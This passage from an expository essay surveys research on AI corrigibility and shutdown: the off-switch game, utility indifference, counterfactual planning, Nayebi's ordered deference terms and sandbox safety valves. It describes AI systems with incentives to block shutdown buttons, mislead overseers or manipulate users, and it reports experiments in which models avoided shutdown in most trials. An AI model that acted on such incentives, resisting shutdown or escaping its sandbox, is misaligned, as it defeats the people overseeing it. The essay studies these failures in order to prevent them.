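Between these extremes, sensible remedies such as showing the person more or giving the assistant more possible messages can make the assistant ask less often. Another version of the example has three operating systems, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. The best assistant asked about both types of code when the person could see only the first digit, but about only one type when the person could see the whole number, and the average value rose from 1 to 1.33. Adding just one message to those the assistant can send may change its best policy from always asking to almost never asking.

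Adding a second robot can also produce unexpected results. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) found cases where a robot became more likely to ask for supervision as the human became less rational.

According to the payoffs in the table, the person loses nothing when the assistant stops asking. But those payoffs might omit something, such as a file the person would have wanted to keep, and the person has a chance to notice the omission only if the assistant asks. Garber and colleagues acknowledge that the payoffs may not capture everything a person cares about, and leave open how often examples like theirs arise in practice.

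### Misleading answers and the cost of asking

Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that the original theorem requires a robot that maximises expected utility, is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and has perfect access to human preferences.

Neth challenges the last of these with an example adapted from Russell, in which a robot might book its owner, Alice, an expensive hotel. The robot thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if she always answers correctly. But the robot may mishear Alice, or she may lie or deceive herself about what she wants. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, the robot does better to book without asking.

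This can happen even if the robot values information. At an error rate of 2%, asking Alice and obeying her answer is worth about 39.7. If the robot instead asked and then made its own decision, it would book even if she said no, because it would put the chance that her "no" was misleading at 16%, and a booking would be worth 45 on average if she wanted it and −5 if she didn't. The theorem on the value of information therefore supports learning what someone says, but not deferring to it.

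The other two assumptions can also fail. Designers may want a system to give extra weight to the worst outcomes, but Neth notes that such a system may prefer to avoid information because it might be misleading. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable for large problems, so a real system can at best approximate it. A system that assigns any probability to updating wrongly will, in some situations, maximise expected utility by refusing free information.

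Neth sees a dilemma for anyone trying to prove that AI systems will defer. Assumptions strong enough to give interesting guarantees may not hold for real systems, and weaker ones that hold more widely prove little. The dilemma does not show that refusals would be common. For example, the household robot that is 90% confident still asks an owner who errs 10% of the time. Neth replies that misleading answers are widespread and that a single refusal could be irreversible.

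The original game also assumes that asking has no downside. If asking annoys the owner, the household robot stops doing so once the annoyance lowers the owner's utility by more than 2, even if the owner never makes mistakes. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), an AI system that is penalised for asking does best by asking only when it has observed that the situation is risky. This saves effort, but it makes oversight depend on the system's ability to recognise risk.

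### Whether broader priors help

One reply to these objections is to make the robot less certain. A robot with a broader prior gives more weight to the possibility that the human knows better, so it should tolerate more human error before it stops deferring. This works in the magazine example.

| Robot's confidence that the owner wants the magazines gone | Value of acting | Value of asking an owner who never errs | Highest error rate at which the robot still asks |
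|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 0 | 6.7 | 50% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 97% | 9.1 | 9.7 | 5.8% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2.0% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

Milli and colleagues' finding about irrelevant features also supports the reply. But in the table, a small increase in the robot's confidence can make the result much worse. If the owner errs 5% of the time, a robot that is 97% confident asks, and one that is 98% confident does not. If the true odds are even, that extra point of confidence lowers the result from 4.25 to −5.

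A broad prior also narrows as the robot learns. Suppose the owner is a collector who keeps the magazines without reading them. Each day they lie untouched, the robot doubles its odds that the owner wants them gone, although a collector who wants to keep them would leave them untouched just as often. With an owner who errs 5% of the time, the robot stops asking once its odds pass 38 to 1. This takes three days if it starts at 90% (9 to 1) and five if it starts at 67% (2 to 1). The broader prior delays the failure by two days but doesn't prevent it, because the robot's model of how people treat things they value is still wrong.

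In Carey's example, a broader prior would have to include the possibility that the system's formula has the wrong sign. Changing the probabilities of $\theta$ has no effect, because the faulty system prefers the risky action for both values. A 1% chance of a sign error would be enough if the system also assumed that the human gives the wrong order one time in 200. An order to take the safe action would then be strong evidence of a sign error, so the system would value the risky action at about −11 and obey.

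But designers who had thought of that error could have checked the sign. The writer Scott Alexander, in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), imagines an AI system that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The system is uncertain about the colour and could learn it from people, but this uncertainty gives it no reason to listen when they object to the paperclips. According to Carey, full protection would require a system to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and reasoning about every possible world and set of values is intractable.

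Too much uncertainty makes a system less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives a noisy signal of what its user wants. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Making it more uncertain than that strengthened its incentive to defer but made it worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

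## Shutdown rules that do not depend on learned preferences

The household robot in the off-switch game asks its owner only while it expects asking to lead to a better outcome, so a wrong estimate of the owner's wishes can stop it from asking. People most need shutdown to work when a system's estimate of human values is wrong, so some researchers specify the shutdown rule separately from that estimate. The rule should then keep working despite the error.

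### Five requirements and a compensation payment

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, list five requirements for a system with a shutdown button:

- It shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing it.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause others to press it.
- It builds other systems, including its own successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
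- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The simplest design gives the system a fixed reward for shutting down once someone presses a shutdown button. The system has an incentive to block the button if that reward is lower than the expected reward from continuing, and to get the button pressed if it is higher, perhaps by doing something harmful enough to alarm people.

Utility indifference, a technique developed by Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the reward to remove both incentives. Let $U_N$ be the normal goal, $U_S$ a goal that rewards shutting down safely, and $a$ the system's action before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button. The combined utility is

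$$U=\begin{cases}U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button}\\ U_S+f(a) & \text{if someone does}\end{cases}$$

$$f(a)=\mathbb E[U_N\mid\text{not pressed};a]-\mathbb E[U_S\mid\text{pressed};a].$$

The first term of $f$ adds the utility expected without the shutdown, and the second cancels the utility expected from $U_S$. Expected utility is then the same with or without a shutdown, so the system will not accept any loss under $U_N$ to make a shutdown more or less likely.

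The reward for shutting down has to equal the value the agent itself expects from continuing. Suppose the agent expects 100 from continuing, the designers' formula gives it a reward of 99 for shutting down, and there is a 10% chance that someone presses the button. Blocking the button raises the expected value from 99.9 to 100, so the agent blocks it if the effort of blocking lowers that value by less than 0.1. If blocking takes no effort, any shortfall in the reward gives the agent a reason to block. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes that the agent knows the true model of the world, but adds that if its model is different, designers should calculate the reward with the agent's model. The agent then stays indifferent even when its model is wrong, because the same errors affect both the value it expects from its plans and the reward.

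### Planning as if nobody will press the button

Soares and colleagues prove that, until someone presses the button, this system acts exactly like one that pursues $U_N$ and believes nobody will ever press it. The system may correctly estimate a 10% chance of a press, but it ignores that chance when it plans. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this "effective disbelief". They compare it to being sure that a coin will land tails, and so being willing to bet on tails at any odds.

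*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) makes the false belief explicit. The agent learns one model of the world from data, plans in a second model that the designers have deliberately changed, and carries out the resulting plan in the real world. Holtman uses this method to build a stop button, among other things. The second model is false by design, but it specifies how the agent should behave rather than describing the world, so there is no reason to check it against observations.

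A system that ignores a likely shutdown will be unprepared for it. Soares and colleagues imagine a system that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that making the cranes respond to the shutdown button lowers $U_N$ by 1, and that cranes that keep moving after a shutdown cause damage of 1,000.

| | Cranes obey the button | Cranes ignore the button |
|---|---|---|
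| $U_N$ if nobody presses it | 99 | 100 |
| $U_S$ if someone presses it | 0 | −1,000 |
| Compensation $f$ | 99 | 1,100 |
| Corrected value if someone presses it | 99 | 100 |

The system chooses cranes that ignore the button. With a 10% chance of shutdown and no compensation, the safe cranes would be worth 89.1 on average and the others −10. The compensation removes this difference because it grows with the damage and offsets it. According to the theorem, the system makes the same choice however small the saving and however large the damage, so it fails the fourth requirement.

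It can also fail the third. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the system if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so just watching the toss is worth 5. If the system builds an arm that presses the button on tails, it values this plan at 10, because heads is the only case without a shutdown. Soares and colleagues think a different kind of counterfactual reasoning might fix this, but they consider the crane problem harder because it comes from the compensation itself. They report that Armstrong's own version avoids the crane problem but still leads to bad gambles.

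### Nayebi's five ordered terms

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, replaces compensation with a separate reward for deferring. The setting is the partially observable off-switch game, and the assistant receives five scores:

- Deference ($U_1$) is +1 if it waits for the human's answer and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off.
- Switch access ($U_2$) is zero if its move leaves the predicted chance that the off-switch works the same as if it had done nothing, and negative otherwise.
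- Truthfulness ($U_3$) is +1 if everything it tells the human is true and −1 otherwise.
- Caution ($U_4$) is minus the average change, again compared with doing nothing, in a set of other measures, such as whether the power supply is intact.
- Task value ($U_5$) is the ordinary usefulness of the result, between $-B$ and $B$.

The assistant maximises $\sum_i\alpha_iU_i$, with weights that decrease from $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$. Nayebi calls this ordering lexicographic, as in a dictionary, where later letters matter only if the earlier ones are the same. A weighted sum can imitate such an ordering because the task value is bounded. It is enough that

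$$\alpha_1>\alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_3>\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_4>\frac{2B}{|c|}\alpha_5,$$

where $c$ is the caution penalty closest to zero that can occur.

With $B=1$ and $c=-1$, the weights 12, 8, 6, 4 and 1 meet these conditions. An assistant that waits but lies, has the largest possible impact and fails at its task scores 12 − 6 − 4 − 1 = 1. One that acts without approval but does everything else perfectly scores −12 + 6 + 1 = −5, so the assistant always waits. Nayebi proves that an assistant following the best policy for one step also leaves the switch working, tells the truth and has no avoidable impact, and maximises task value only as far as these priorities allow.

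None of the first four scores depends on how well the human judges, so this assistant would ask even an owner who answered at random, whereas the household robot stopped asking an owner who erred more than 18% of the time. The assistant also asks about everything, which is slow. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that technical solutions to shutdown carry a high "safety tax" on performance, and that the arguments for needing them rest on assumptions that still lack support.

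### Testing whether the switch still works

To calculate $U_2$, the assistant needs a test of whether the off-switch works. In Nayebi's test, a state passes if waiting and then receiving an "off" reply would lead to a shutdown state. A 2025 version counted every state that follows an "off" reply as a shutdown state. Every state therefore passed the test, even if someone had cut the cable and the assistant would keep running after the reply. In Nayebi's February 2026 version, a state counts as shutdown only if the assistant is actually off.

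The theorem could not have exposed this mistake, because its proof relies on waiting not disabling the switch, which is true under either definition.

### How much learning error the proof tolerates

A real assistant would have to learn the five terms and would plan imperfectly. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ be the largest error in its learned total score, and $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ the amount by which its policy falls short of the best true score. Nayebi proves for one step that

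$$\Pr(\text{failure})\le\Big(\frac1{\Delta_1}+\frac1{\Delta_2}+\frac1{\Delta_3}\Big)\big(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}+4\varepsilon_{\text{model}}\big).$$

The agent fails if it acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has an avoidable impact. The margins $\Delta_1$, $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$ measure by how much the weights satisfy the three conditions above. $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are twice the difference between the left and right sides of the first and second conditions, respectively, and $\Delta_3$ is $|c|$ times that difference for the third.

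With the sample weights, the margins are 6, 6 and 2, and their reciprocals add up to 5/6. If the model error is 0.01 and the planning shortfall is 0.02, the chance of failure is at most 5/6 × 0.06, or 5%. Doubling both the error and the shortfall raises the bound to 10%, so the guarantee weakens gradually.

However, the model error is the largest error in any possible situation. Nayebi's abstract describes the terms as learned to a given mean-squared error, which is a much weaker condition. Suppose the assistant scores everything correctly except in one situation in a million, where it scores acting without approval as if it had waited. Its score there is wrong by 24, so the bound is at least 80, which is too large to rule anything out. If all situations were equally common, the mean-squared error would still be below 0.001.

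The theorem for many steps is much more fragile. It uses a discount factor $\gamma$ and requires each margin to exceed $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest possible score for one round, so that future rewards can't outweigh waiting now. With the sample weights, the largest score is 31, so $\gamma$ must be below 1/32. Nayebi's appendix raises $\alpha_4$ to get a general limit of 1/3, but leaves out the increases in the other weights that the ordering then requires. With those included, $\gamma$ must be below 1/10 whatever the weights, so the assistant can hardly plan ahead. For larger values of $\gamma$, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards but doesn't work out how this would affect the margins.

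The bound also grows by a factor of about $1/\gamma$ with each round. With the sample weights, the same errors as before and $\gamma=0.02$, the bound is 11% for one round and over 500% for two. Keeping it at 5% requires a total error of about 0.0005 for two rounds and 0.00001 for three. If there is no error and the margins are large enough, the chance of failure is zero for any number of rounds.

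Nayebi meets the fourth requirement by assuming that every system the assistant creates inherits the same five terms. If an attacker rewrites the terms, no general procedure can determine whether the altered assistant will ever misbehave, though it is feasible to check whether it does so within a limited number of steps. Nayebi notes that the results are not "a turn-key solution for current LLMs".

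### What still has to be right

The assistant has to recognise a command to shut down. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen AI models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Telling them to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a separate study of three models, Rajamanoharan and Nanda eliminated the resistance by explaining exactly how to shut down. Some apparent resistance may therefore be confusion about the command.

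Designers also have to define what shutting down means. Soares and colleagues point out that a system could endanger people nearby if it simply stopped controlling heavy machinery, but that letting it dismantle a half-finished building before shutting down could keep part of the system running for days.

Predicting which actions disable the switch is harder, because it depends on the world model. Suppose the assistant proposes turning off a circuit that seems unused, but the circuit powers the receiver for the off-switch. If its model leaves out this connection, the assistant predicts no change and $U_2$ is zero. If the owner doesn't know about the connection either, they approve. The error bound does not cover this mistake because Nayebi defines $U_2$ by the assistant's own beliefs, so an assistant with a false belief can calculate the score correctly and have a model error of zero.

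The assistant may not act cautiously even if it suspects that the circuit matters. The sample weights assume that impacts are all or nothing. If the assistant sees a 1% chance that the circuit matters, its penalty is around 0.1, which can be outweighed by the choice of proposal, since that can change the task score by up to 2. Weights of 1,200, 800, 600, 400 and 1 would make a caution penalty of 0.01 decisive, but the assistant would then have to learn the deference term about 60 times more precisely for the same bound on failure. Nayebi also suggests rounding small impacts up, which makes the assistant treat trivial risks as serious ones, or ignoring impacts below some level, which could make it ignore the 1% risk.

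People also have to notice when shutdown is needed. Nayebi shows that an assistant can satisfy the shutdown requirements and still do harm if its overseer approves everything. The proof that people benefit therefore assumes "vigilance", meaning that the human chooses shutdown whenever the available evidence suggests that acting would be worse. It also assumes that shutting down is not harmful on average. If the owner is equally likely to want the magazines gone or kept, and errs with probability $e$ when asked, then always asking is worth 5 − 15$e$. At an error rate of 40% that is −1, so the owner would be better off with the robot switched off.

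The many-step proof of benefit requires zero learning error, even with a vigilant human, because it covers cases where shutting down is as valuable as the best task result. If shutting down has no value, the same argument works with some learning error.

The assistant's estimate of human values also affects what it tells the human. Among true statements with no avoidable impact, it picks the one with the highest expected task value. If it wrongly values a harmful plan, it will pick the true statements most likely to get that plan approved. Nayebi relies on the caution term to block misleading statements that lead to irreversible outcomes, but the term doesn't block harm that its measures fail to detect. Soares and colleagues argued in 2015 that a penalty for deception gives a system with the wrong goal a reason to look for ways of influencing people that the definition of deception doesn't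 cover.

### One small module or a whole model of values

Carey showed with a hard-coded shutdown command that a separate rule can limit the damage from a faulty value model. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, simple module whose code engineers could ideally verify, rather than on an entire prior and reward function. If each part of a system independently has a 0.1% chance of containing a serious error, a value model with 1,000 parts has a 63% chance of containing at least one, while a module with ten parts has a 1% chance.

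| Error | Robot that defers because it is unsure about human values | Assistant with Nayebi's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sign in the estimate of human values | May ignore every order | Still asks, but argues for harmful actions |
| Overestimates how often people err | May stop asking | Still asks |
| Does not know which circuit powers the switch | May cut the power | May cut the power |
| Mistakes "stop" for "continue" | Keeps going | Keeps going |
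| Wrong sign in the deference term | Has no such term | Never asks |

A mistake in the module can do as much harm as one in the value model, as the last row shows, but it is easier to find. Verifying the module is not enough. Carey also requires that the rest of the system have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a small incentive to keep it, even if the system's rewards and prior are wrong. Nayebi's deference term is small enough to check by hand, but the terms for switch access and caution depend on the assistant's whole model of its surroundings.

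Other designs change the preferences themselves. Elliott Thornley proves, in a theorem that Thorstad describes, that under certain conditions an agent will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers its prospects without a shutdown to its prospects after one. Thornley proposes giving agents no preference between futures of different lengths. Clark notes that this would not require any uncertainty about their goals. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes a strict ordering in which no amount of task value can outweigh shutdown. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that this works only if the surrounding infrastructure can cope when the system stops. It recommends external limits on what a system can do, because these don't need the system's cooperation.

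Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, tries to rely less on human judgement, because people may be unable to tell when a system has become dangerous, or may not want to give up its benefits. Conitzer would give the system the main goal of shutting itself down and the secondary goal of doing useful work. The system runs inside a weak sandbox, with a shutdown button just outside and a much stronger sandbox around both. Any dangerous capability should be enough to escape the weak sandbox. For example, visiting a certain public website could shut the system down, so a system that gained free access to the internet would use it to switch itself off.

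The designers then need a correct list of dangerous capabilities, and each capability has to open the weak sandbox before it can do harm outside. If they overlook a way of manipulating people through text messages, the system may become able to manipulate its users before it can reach the button. It would have a reason to use that ability to get itself shut down, whatever else that involved. Conitzer also worries that after each shutdown, developers might simply strengthen the weak sandbox and restart the system.
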